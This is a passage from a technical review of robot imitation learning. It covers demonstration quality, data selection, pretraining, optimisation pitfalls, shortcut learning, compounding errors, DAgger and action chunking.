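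Differences in speed can make a policy harder to learn even when every operator follows the same path. Many policies predict a fixed number of actions from one image. If one operator moves twice as fast as another, the actions paired with the same image can reach the target in one recording but get only halfway there in the other. This variation is usually of no use to the robot, unlike demonstrations that pass an obstacle on different sides.

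Shi and colleagues removed the variation in speed by training a small network to predict the typical speed in each situation. They then took a shorter or longer stretch of each recording, so that its speed matched the prediction, and resampled it to the usual number of actions. A single constant speed would have been simpler, but it would have removed the pause needed for pouring and the slow approach needed for inserting a plug. Some pauses are part of the skill, unlike the idle opening frames that taught Cowling's policies to stay still. With the adjustment in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as the team had gained from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

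Corrections are harder to judge because they can make the demonstrator more successful while making the policy less successful. *The Curse of Precision* compared two scripted experts. The cautious one realigned the peg twice at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98 per cent of the time at 5 millimetres. The direct one pushed the peg straight in and succeeded about half the time, and the team kept only its successes. Training on the direct expert instead of the cautious one lowered the limit $c$ from 2.35 to 1.27 millimetres. The cautious expert sometimes realigned and sometimes pushed after nearly the same image at the entrance, and the policy had no memory of how many times it had realigned.

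The blindfolded operators' searching movements produced better policies than direct insertion did, which seems to conflict with this finding. But those policies had to insert shapes that were not in the training data, where searching is useful, whereas the scripted experts' policies were trained and tested on the same kind of peg. A correction helps if the policy will need it and can tell from its inputs when to make it.

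Human data also show that unsteady demonstrations can produce worse policies. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), operators fitted gears together either by direct control or with software that adjusted their commands. Both policies were trained on the same number of successful demonstrations. The one trained on assisted data grasped the gear in 19 of 20 rollouts and inserted it in 9, while the one trained on direct control grasped it in 6 and never inserted it. If the policies were equally good at insertion, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 800 comparisons. The paper attributes the difference to large corrections, abrupt recoveries and accidental contacts in the direct recordings.

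### What a worse demonstration is worth

A developer with recordings from skilled and unskilled operators has to decide whether to use them all. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) sets out a way to measure this in simulation. It trains policies on sets of several sizes, with none, half or all of the recordings from worse operators. It then works out $k(p)$, the number of times larger a set must be to match the better operators' success rate when a share $p$ of it comes from the worse ones. If every recording kept its own value in the mixture, the result would be

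$$\frac{1}{k(p)} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{k(1)}$$

Suppose a set of recordings from the worse operators alone has to be four times as large as one from the better operators to train an equally good policy. A half-and-half mixture should then need 1.6 times as many recordings as the better operators' set. If it needs twice as many, the worse half adds nothing, because the better half would do as well alone. If it needs more than twice as many, the worse recordings do harm and the developer should leave them out.

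Labels such as "better" and "worse" apply to operators, but a skilled operator can make a bad recording. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, score each recording by its effect on the policy's success. They first train a policy on everything and run it, counting a successful rollout as $R=1$ and a failure as $R=-1$. The score of a recording $\xi$ is then

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

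where $\tau$ is a rollout. $\Psi_a$ estimates how much likelier the policy would become to take action $a'$ in situation $s'$ if training gave the recorded pair $(s,a)$ more weight. A recording scores well if it encourages the actions in successful rollouts and discourages those in failed ones. The developer drops the lowest-scoring recordings and trains again.

Agia and colleagues matched the best diffusion policies on robomimic, a collection of simulated tasks with human demonstrations, using less than a third of the data. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses a related score that compares recordings with withheld examples rather than with rollouts. The largest gains it reports over methods that compare features of the situations and actions are 23.2 per cent in simulation and 30.0 per cent on a real robot. In both papers, the researchers tested their own methods.

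This kind of selection works poorly for rare events. *CUPID* scores a recording based only on what happened in the rollouts. If no cup tipped over in them, the score is a poor measure of the value of the one recording in which the operator caught a tipping cup. A developer who keeps only the top-scoring third may throw that recording away.

Most datasets contain few such events. If an event happens in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 37 per cent chance that it never appears in 100 recordings, and 299 are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Collecting 50 examples would take about 5,000 ordinary recordings. Failing every time the event occurs lowers average success by only one percentage point, but those failures may include the breakages and injuries. Staging the event 50 times takes far fewer recordings than waiting for it to happen that often. Operators can also record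 corrections in the situations that the policy's own mistakes produce.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining reduces the need for demonstrations by making some policies much more likely than others before the robot sees the task. In the bound, this is like shrinking the class. If only a thousand of the million policies remained, the guarantee for a 5-point shortfall would take about 1,700 demonstrations instead of 2,800. The smaller class helps only if it still contains a good policy.

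Lin and colleagues' pouring policy scored 0.90 with a vision network pretrained only on ordinary images, but 0.03 with the same network trained from scratch. The pretrained network also had to keep learning, since the policy scored zero when the team froze the network's weights.

Generalist AI makes the most ambitious claim about pretraining on physical interaction. Its model GEN-1, announced in April 2026, was pretrained on over half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost recording devices, with no robot data. The company says that GEN-1 reaches 99 per cent success on several tasks with about one hour of robot data for each. The announcement gives success rates for three tasks.

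| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns is the best evidence for pretraining, because the company describes them as versions of the same model. GEN-1 used more data and computing, and added reinforcement learning, human guidance and new ways of running the model. The company's figures don't separate the effects of these changes, so the 99 per cent can't be attributed to behaviour cloning alone.

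The claim is also remarkable more for its success rate than for using an hour of robot data. If folding a box takes half a minute, an hour holds about 120 demonstrations, which is within the range of Cowling's experiments.

Generalist AI discloses the size of its dataset, some long runs without human intervention (including 200 boxes and 1,800 packed blocks), and that not every task it tried reached 99 per cent. It does not disclose how many trials the percentages are based on, how many tasks it tried, how much the objects and surroundings varied, the size of the model, or whether the hour includes the robot's own practice during reinforcement learning. Two hundred consecutive successes would imply, with 95 per cent confidence, an underlying success rate above 98.5 per cent, but only if the company did not pick the run from among many and if "without intervention" means without failure. The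 post includes no results from independent groups.

### More of the same, more variety or better demonstrations

Before recording new demonstrations, a developer can often improve the existing data by cutting idle time from the start of recordings, making speeds more consistent and leaving out recordings that make the policy worse. These changes require a training run and some test rollouts, but no operator time.

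Recording more demonstrations in the same setting is a good choice when the robot will work in that setting and its success rate is still rising with the data. This was true of Cowling's ACT policies between 12 and 100 demonstrations. If the robot will encounter new rooms or objects, the next demonstrations should come from new rooms and objects. A developer who has about 450 demonstrations from 8 room-object pairs and can record as many again can compare the two options using Lin and colleagues' scores. Doubling the demonstrations within the same 8 pairs left the scores almost unchanged, at 0.63 for pouring and 0.56 for the mouse task. Spreading the same total over 16 pairs gave 0.77 and 0.84.

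Better demonstrations are worth the effort when success has levelled off even in the familiar scene and the policy's sensors are good enough for a human to do the task. The developer can test whether better demonstrations would help by training separate policies on equal numbers of recordings from different operators or methods. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) uses 100 successful recordings per condition, so the number of recordings each group produced doesn't affect the comparison. If one operator's recordings clearly produce the best policy, that operator should show the others the method before anyone records in the new rooms.

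## When training settles on a poor solution

Better recordings help only if training finds a policy that makes good use of them. Training uses gradient descent, which starts from initial weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest from the current weights. It never compares distant settings of the weights, so it can stop at a poor one even when the policy class contains a much better one.

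### A local optimum and a plateau

Suppose a policy has a single weight $w$, and its loss is

$$L(w) = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-w^2} - e^{-(w-4)^2}$$

The loss curve has two dips, one at $w=0$, where the loss is 0.5, and one at $w=4$, where it is almost zero. Between them, the loss rises to 0.97 near $w=1.9$. Each training step moves $w$ downhill by 0.1 times the slope. Training that starts at $w=1$ settles at $w=0$, a **local optimum**, because any small change in $w$ from there would raise the loss. Training that starts at $w=2$ reaches $w=4$.

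Training that starts at $w=7$ also reaches 4, but the slope at the start is only 0.0007. Roughly the first 2,500 steps cross a nearly flat stretch, called a **plateau**, where the loss falls from 0.9999 to 0.99. About 85 more steps bring it down to 0.01.

Both faults appear as a flat line on a chart of the loss, but they need different repairs. The developer can wait out the plateau, or cross it in about 500 steps by making each step five times as large. Neither helps at $w=0$, where training has to start again from another initial weight. Five starts take five times the computing, but the developer can pick the one with the lowest training loss without any rollouts.

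The learning-rate schedule can also stop training too early, because many schedules shrink the size of each update to zero by a planned end. When Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on 100 and 200 demonstrations, its error on withheld demonstrations still fell by 4.6 and 5.7 per cent in the second half of training, as the schedule ran out. Larger datasets also need more updates. Training ten times longer cut that error by 2 per cent with 12 demonstrations and by 29 per cent with 200. A longer schedule requires only more computing time.

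### Why large networks seldom get stuck

To trap the search, the loss has to rise on only two sides when there is one weight, but in every direction when there are a million. If each of 100 directions curved up or down independently with equal probability, all of them would curve up about once in $10^{30}$ cases. Real directions are not independent, so this calculation explains why bad local optima might be rare but doesn't prove that they are.

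The proofs need strong assumptions. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) reviews several. In linear networks, which only multiply and add, every local minimum of the loss is also a global one. Networks with more neurons than training examples have no bad valleys. Roughly, a last layer with that many adjustable weights can match every training output, just as $n$ unknowns can usually satisfy $n$ equations. But Cowling's 200 demonstrations contain about 100,000 frames, and his networks had no layer nearly that wide.

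Training can settle on a poor solution when a network is only just large enough for its task. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studied small networks trained to copy another network of the same kind. When the student had exactly as many neurons as the teacher, a perfect copy was possible, yet the final losses clustered at a few distinct levels, each produced by a family of bad minima. When a student with 19 neurons was trained to copy a teacher with 17, most losses ended near zero. Extra width can therefore help training find a good solution even when the smaller network has enough capacity, but it also uses more memory and slows decisions.

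Large networks can still miss a better solution without getting stuck at a high loss. For example, some diffusion policies pushed the T-shaped block in only one direction, but the same networks used both directions after a change in training.

### Low loss from the wrong cue

If training loss stays high but another run of the same network reaches a lower loss, the search is at fault. A policy can also reach a low loss and still fail because it relies on a **shortcut**, a feature that accompanies the right action in the recordings but is not the reason for it. In that case the fault lies in the objective and the data, and a better search does not help because the shortcut already gives a low loss.

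de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In most frames that show braking, the light is already on, so a policy that brakes whenever it is on predicts the driver well. On the road, that policy never brakes first, so the light never comes on. Covering the dashboard would give the policy less information and make it a better driver.

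"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested the effect of showing a policy its previous action in simulated control tasks and Atari games. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. Without the previous action, policies' scores approached the expert's as the data grew. Policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, they had a lower validation loss than the policies that didn't see it, but also a lower score.

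A policy that remembers earlier observations can infer its previous action from them, even if nothing displays that action, and learn to repeat it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver brakes half the time and switches between braking and accelerating once in 300 frames. A policy that gives a switch a probability of 1/300, whatever the traffic light shows, has an average log loss of 0.022, which is 97 per cent lower than the 0.69 of a policy that treats both actions as equally likely. But if the copycat policy always takes its most likely action, it never starts moving from a stop.

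Wen and colleagues trained policies on pairs of consecutive observations for six simulated robots, then used a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the policies' actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 38 times smaller for the policy than for the expert. Some of the policies for a running robot never started to move, much like Cowling's arms.

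Newer policies can have the opposite problem. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues found that regression policies repeated themselves more than the demonstrators did, but that the actions of diffusion policies depended far too little on earlier ones. Part of that difference may come from the random noise with which a diffusion policy starts each action. They trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, and report that this tripled the success of policies with long memories. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that reconstruction did not always help, and that some of the gain came from freezing the image-processing network, which Torne and colleagues had treated as a way to save computation.

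### Removing the misleading input

The simplest way to fix a shortcut is to remove the input that makes it possible. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) removed readings of the robot's own position, which can let a policy replay recorded paths instead of looking for the object. Without them, average success on real robots rose from 0 to 85 per cent at new heights and from 6 to 64 per cent at new horizontal positions. But the cameras then have to show everything the task requires, and these robots needed two wide-angle cameras on the wrist.

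Removing an input also removes any useful information it contains. Wen and colleagues instead train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to remove information about that action from those features, except what it shares with the next action. This method requires the developer to know in advance which cue is misleading.

The method of de Haan and colleagues does not need that knowledge. It trains one network with random subsets of the inputs hidden, then runs the policy or queries the expert to find the subset that works. Twenty inputs have over a million subsets, so the method tests some of them and uses the results to estimate which inputs matter. It still requires access to the robot or the expert, and camera images are hard to divide into separate inputs.

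### Shortcuts in generalist robot policies

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on such a collection to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three reached for a can of cola instead, which is a task that appears only in a different part of the training data.

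Xing and colleagues measure the link between the instruction and an irrelevant feature, such as the camera position, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large datasets that share neither instructions nor camera positions, the link is

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of instructions and camera positions within the two datasets, in bits. With one instruction and one camera position in each, $C=0$ and the link is 1. With four of each, all equally common, $C=8$ and the link is 1/3. But the camera position still reveals which dataset a recording belongs to, and so rules out half the instructions. Variety within each dataset weakens the shortcut, and only overlap between the datasets can remove it.

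They confirmed the value of overlap on a real arm. They fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a model already trained on large robot datasets, on one task filmed from one side and another task filmed from the other. When they swapped the camera positions, the model succeeded in 20 per cent of rollouts and often did the wrong task. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both sides, raised success to 75 per cent and eliminated the wrong-task errors. Generating the missing views by computer instead raised success to 55 per cent without new recordings. The experiment is small, but it shows that pretraining does not prevent shortcuts.

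More variety can also make the problem worse. In simulation, increasing the number of camera positions from two to ten, with a different position for each task, cut success on new combinations of task and position to zero. The extra recordings have to break the link between task and position, for example by showing the same task from several positions and several tasks from the same position.

Standard benchmarks can hide these shortcuts. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6 per cent of rollouts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same model with instructions. The scenes usually showed what to do. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) likewise found that published models kept high success rates on another benchmark when given no instructions. When instructed to do something new in a familiar scene, the models tended to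 do the task they had learned there.

### Equal loss, different rollouts

Two versions of a policy can have almost the same loss and behave very differently, even when they are one training update apart. Block, Foster and colleagues studied this in a simulated two-legged walker in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023). The demonstrator was a trained program that always acted the same way in the same situation. The learner had enough data and capacity, with 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each and the same type of network as the demonstrator. Its validation loss fell smoothly, but its reward swung wildly between saved versions, or checkpoints.

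Fresh recordings at every training step did not stop the swings, and neither did larger networks or standard regularisation. Block and colleagues trace the swings to noise in training. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, so the weights keep jittering around their best values. This barely affects the error in one action, but an error that grows by 1 per cent with each action is about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 actions.

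Larger batches and a quickly falling learning rate reduced the swings but made training much more expensive. Averaging the weights worked best. Alongside the current weights $\theta_t$, the computer keeps a moving average,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\theta_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1}$$

and the robot uses $\tilde\theta$.

A model with one weight shows why this can matter so much. Suppose the walker falls whenever the weight is more than 0.2 from its best value, the step size is 0.1, and the noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of 1. Under squared error, the current weight makes the walker fall 38 per cent of the time, while the average with $\gamma=0.01$ makes it fall 0.3 per cent of the time. Their expected losses (half the mean squared error) are 0.526 and 0.502, so the loss hardly distinguishes them.

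In Block and colleagues' experiments, averaging reduced the swings in every setting and never lowered performance. They found similar instability in language models, where checkpoints a few updates apart continued the same story differently. Instability varied by task, though. Swings were milder in some of the other simulated robots, and a separate check found little instability in a simulated quadcopter.

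Averaging requires a second copy of the weights, and the average lags behind when the weights are still improving quickly. In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) add a correction based on how far the weights have moved from their starting values. It outperformed ordinary averaging when they fine-tuned language models, but they only conjecture that it would help in imitation learning. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) reports that averaging can replace the last phase of learning-rate decay, which would offset some of the overhead of averaging.

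The evidence from real robots is thin. Cowling compared 11 pairs of policies trained with and without averaging, and their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by at most 1.5 per cent. Averaging made no difference to the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ or of Diffusion Policy trained without the idle opening frames. With those frames left in, two averaged policies started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts and their unaveraged counterparts in 2 of 20. But he trained each member of a pair separately, and the share of rollouts in which his SmolVLA policies started moving varied widely between seeds, so differences between training runs could explain the gap. A developer who trains several seeds has to run rollouts of each, since the loss does not show which is best.

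The choice of checkpoint can even reverse the result of a comparison. Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, trained ACT with and without one of its components on a simulated task of passing a cube between two grippers. The full version led by 4.4 percentage points when the final checkpoints were compared, but trailed by 4.1 when the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss were used. Both differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

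### A latent plan that the decoder ignores

Kang removed the encoder, the network that produces ACT's hidden code during training. A code like this, or **latent variable**, could represent a plan, such as passing an obstacle on the left. But the decoder, which produces the actions, may learn not to use it. Researchers call this posterior collapse.

With ACT's default penalty weight of 10, ignoring the code gives the lower loss. Using the code to distinguish left from right takes 0.69 units of information, which would add 6.9 to the loss. The prediction error in Kang's trained models was about 0.09, so even removing all of it would not offset the penalty unless the weight were below about 0.13.

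A lower weight doesn't guarantee that the decoder will use the code. Early in training the code is mostly noise, so the decoder may learn to do without it, and the encoder then gets little signal to improve. Kang lists three fixes: raising the penalty gradually, exempting a small amount of information from it, or updating the encoder more often. Each adds computing time or settings to tune.

When the robot acts, ACT sets the code to zero, and none of these repairs changes that. When Kang built a hidden choice into the demonstrations and used a small enough penalty, the code helped reconstruct the recorded actions, but a test found no improvement in the policy's success rate. Some methods for play data instead train another network to choose the plan from the current situation and the goal.

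If the code does nothing, the simplest repair is to remove the encoder, which holds a third of the parameters in one version of ACT. The original ACT paper reported that removing it cut the success rate of policies trained on human demonstrations from 35 to 2 per cent. Kang could not reproduce the drop. Over ten pairs of training runs on the original images, the version with the encoder did 3.3 points better, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.0 points worse to 13.6 points better. This interval rules out a loss as large as the published one in these settings, but not a moderate one.

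### An adversarial imitator that covers one mode

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains the policy against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. Because the policy practises in the environment, it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. But it may settle on one of the demonstrator's ways of doing a task and abandon the others, a failure called **mode collapse**.

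Suppose the demonstrators pass a post on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but the policy always goes left. The best discriminator gives a left pass a probability of $0.5/(0.5+1)$, or one third, of being a demonstration, and a right pass a probability of 1. Going right would therefore earn more reward, but the policy never goes right, so it never receives that reward. A policy that went each way half the time would fit the demonstrations better, so this is a failure of the search.

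Sources disagree about what GAIL does with several modes. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes the collapsed policy as an average of the demonstrators' strategies, and *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) also predicts that it will interpolate between them. In the post example, interpolating would be a worse fit than always going left. An ideal discriminator would lead the policy to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0.22 for a policy that always goes left and 0.69, its maximum, for one that always steers into the middle, where no demonstrator goes. Interpolation is more plausible when the strategies are close enough for one broad distribution to overlap them all.

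Covering one mode is harmless if that side of the post stays clear, but in other cases it can leave the task unfinished. In *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (2022), the collapsed policy repeated only the high-reward part of a motion. The researchers used a Wasserstein loss and gave the discriminator several consecutive observations so that it could learn to reject incomplete motions.

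To keep several strategies, InfoGAIL gives the policy a code that selects among them and learns, without labels, which strategy each value of the code selects. *f-Divergence Minimization* warns that recovering every strategy this way can be very slow. *Triple-GAIL* (2020) instead uses strategy labels, which someone has to provide. Both GAIL methods still need practice in the environment, which on a real robot takes time and risks damage.

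## Situations the demonstrations do not cover

A policy trained by adversarial imitation acts in its environment during training, so it encounters the results of its own mistakes before anyone relies on it. A cloned policy usually encounters them for the first time in use. The demonstrations it learned from show little about how to recover, because the demonstrator seldom got into trouble.

### How one mistake leads to more

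Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step while it is on the demonstrator's path, and every step off the path costs 1. A rollout has 100 steps. If the policy returns to the path immediately after each mistake, the expected cost is 100 × 0.001, or 0.1. If it never returns, each step costs 1 whenever a mistake has occurred at that step or earlier, and the expected cost is

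$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{t}\right)\approx 4.9$$

The policy is equally accurate on the demonstrator's path with or without recovery, but its cost is 49 times higher without recovery. Lengthening the rollout to 200 steps doubles the cost with recovery to 0.2 and nearly quadruples the cost without recovery to 18.8.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the horizon. To see why, let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the policy departs from the demonstrator's action at step $t$, measured in situations the demonstrator reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average over all steps. Until its first mistake, the policy is in exactly those situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that, the policy can lose at most 1 at each of the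 $H-t+1$ steps that remain. Therefore

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\;=\;H^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps over which that mistake can keep lowering performance. In the example, the bound is 10, about twice the actual drop in performance, because it treats every mistake as if it came at the first step. The horizon-free bound for log loss does not contradict this bound, because it holds the total reward of a rollout fixed and measures error over whole rollouts.

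A tighter proof would not remove the square. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. If the program errs once in 1,000 predictions when given the correct previous item, their formula gives up to 4.7 errors in 100 items when it must use its own previous prediction instead.

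### DAgger

More recordings of the demonstrator's usual path can lower $\epsilon$, but they don't teach the policy to recover. Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects recordings where the policy actually goes:

1. The demonstrator records some rollouts, and training fits a first policy to them.
2. That policy controls the system, mistakes included, while a computer records the situations it reaches.
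3. The demonstrator labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken. The labels do not affect the rollout.
4. The developer adds the labelled situations to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the demonstrator can also make some of the decisions, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

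In one DAgger experiment, a person supplied the correct joystick position for images from a racing game, and a simple linear controller trained on these examples steered the kart five times a second. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. With ordinary demonstrations, extra laps brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly identical and did not include any recoveries from the edge. With DAgger, the kart never fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each, or roughly 50 minutes of driving at about 1,000 images a lap. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between policies from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

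In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the demonstrations never included that position. DAgger's policies also got stuck at first, but they were then trained on the planner's labels for those moments and learned to jump free.

### When the linear guarantee holds

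For DAgger, Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds one of the policies satisfies

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,H\,\epsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy in the class, measured over the situations reached in all $N$ rounds. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can bring the kart back to the middle of the track in about five steps, $u$ is about 5. With an error of 0.001 over 100 steps, the first term is then 0.5.

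The bound is linear in $H$ only if $u$ does not grow with $H$, so the demonstrator must be able to recover from the policy's mistakes. If the robot knocks a glass off the table, no later action restores it. In that case $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again.

A small $\epsilon_N$ also requires a policy class that can fit the labels from every round, including those for the odd situations that early policies reached. DAgger does not fix a missing camera or a network that is too small. The proof also assumes that the training method's average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. The kart's linear controller, which has a bowl-shaped loss, meets this condition, but large neural networks generally aren't guaranteed to. The number of rounds in the theorem grows at least in proportion to $uH$, or to its square when each round provides only a few rollouts.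 The kart needed far fewer rounds than that for laps of 1,000 steps.

DAgger requires someone to let a faulty policy control the machine, which is acceptable in a racing game but may not be on a road. The human also has to steer without affecting the kart, which follows the policy's commands, so they lose the feedback people normally use to correct their steering. If they label a rollout live, their reaction time can also pair a label with a later image than the one they were responding to. An operator can instead take over when the policy is about to fail and record the correction, which restores normal feedback. But this produces labels only where the operator chose to step in, which may be too late to show how to avoid the problem.

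### Why continuous actions can be worse

The quadratic bound counts mistakes, which makes sense when the action is a button press or a word. But a policy's steering angle almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. If every small difference counts as a mistake, $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, however good the policy is. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for a simple class of functions, a learner with $n$ examples can predict the right value to within about $1/n$ but almost never predicts it exactly.

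The useful measure for continuous actions is the size of the error, and size can grow by a constant factor at each step. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this can happen even on a machine that is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away by itself. They construct problems in which a policy can match the demonstrator to within a small error $\epsilon_n$ on the demonstrator's path, but the extra cost in a rollout is at least a constant times

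$$\min\left\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how abruptly the policy's action can change with the situation. Before it reaches the cap, the growth factor is about 130 over 100 steps and 17,000 over 200.

The proof centers on two machines that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each machine's state consists of two numbers. The first number is always zero in the relevant recordings, so they do not show how to respond if it drifts. Without any commands, both machines bring it back to zero. But on the first machine, this correction depends on the second number's influence on the first, and the demonstrator's commands cancel that influence, as do the commands of a policy that copies the demonstrator.

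In one version of the pair, each step multiplies the drift by $1.4+a$ on the first machine and by $-0.9+a$ on the second, where $a$ is the strength of the policy's response to drift. The demonstrator knows which machine it is controlling, so it uses $a=-1.4$ on the first and $a=0.9$ on the second, which removes the drift in one step. The learner has to choose a single value without knowing which machine it is controlling. Its safest choice is $a=-0.25$, which gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so the drift grows by 15 per cent a step on either machine. At that rate, a drift of one millimetre exceeds a metre after 50 steps.

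The result depends on three assumptions about the learner:

- It doesn't know how the machine responds to commands. If it did, it could consider only policies that are stable on that machine.
- It can't practise, and it can't ask the demonstrator for more labels.
- Its policy is simple: the action changes smoothly with the current situation, depends on nothing earlier, and has random noise of the same kind everywhere.

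Within these limits, the training method makes no difference. The theorem covers behaviour cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without practice, and even reinforcement learning from the recordings with a known reward. Dividing a steering angle into discrete tokens does not avoid the problem either, because the rounding error can also compound.

This example is a contrived worst case. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated it, random commands did better than every learned policy, which would not happen on a task such as hanging up a mug. But as training went on, the validation loss fell while the policies performed worse in rollouts, and that fault could occur elsewhere.

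A policy can avoid the construction by violating the third assumption. In the simulation, a diffusion policy did better than one trained with squared error, and executing several actions at a time helped further. The demonstrator in this problem has only one way of acting, so diffusion policies may have an advantage besides being able to represent several ways of acting. But a more general theorem shows that many noisy policies without memory are still affected, though large errors may then be rare.

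Ordinary behaviour cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the demonstrator's states are spread out enough in every direction and the demonstrator can steady the machine. If the machine is unstable when left alone, changing the policy is not enough. Simchowitz and colleagues construct unstable problems in which the error can double at every step for any method that learns only from the demonstrator's recordings, even if its policy has a memory. After 20 steps of doubling, an error of one millionth grows to about 1.

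### Executing several actions from one observation

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) turns two of these workarounds into practical methods. The first is **action chunking**, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation and the robot executes them before the policy receives another observation.

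Executing a chunk of several actions between observations can stop the deviation from growing, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a stable machine shrinks any deviation by 20 per cent a step, but the policy's reaction can multiply the deviation by 5 at each observation. If the policy observes at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 5 × 0.8, or 4, per step. If it observes every eight steps, the factor is 5 × 0.8⁸, or 0.84, per chunk, and the deviation shrinks. A policy whose reaction multiplies the deviation by 10 would need chunks of 11 steps, so the required length rises slowly with the multiplier.

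Zhang and colleagues prove a general version. If the machine is stable on its own and the chunks are long enough, the error in a rollout is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's path, however long the rollout. This guarantee requires the robot to execute the chunk, so it does not cover a robot that predicts 20 actions and executes only the first. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while the number of actions predicted mattered much less.

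Many robot arms satisfy the stability condition because the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. A policy that directly sets the joint forces of a walking robot cannot rely on such a controller. Long action chunks also delay the policy's response to anything unexpected.

For unstable machines, Zhang and colleagues change the demonstrations instead. They add a small random disturbance to each command before the machine executes it, but record the demonstrator's original command as the label. The disturbances push the machine slightly off course, and the demonstrator's next commands show how to bring it back. Some demonstrations have to be recorded without disturbances, because disturbances can also shift the average path. A policy trained only on disturbed recordings may learn that shifted path, even if it fits the recordings well.

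Adding noise during the demonstrations produces recovery data in one round, without running an unfinished policy. In a simulated running robot, enough noise did about as well as more elaborate methods that collect data over several rounds. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than simple noise because the early policies' rollouts were so poor. The theory assumes that the demonstrator can recover from the disturbances and that the machine responds smoothly. The second assumption may not hold when a gripper touches an object. A human operator would also have to work against the disturbances, and large ones could make the demonstrations fail.

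### Acting on an old observation

Roboticists usually give three other reasons why chunking works. It may reproduce how human actions depend on one another over time, reduce the number of decisions in a rollout, or teach the network better internal features. Lazzati and colleagues tested all three and found that a simpler change often works as well.

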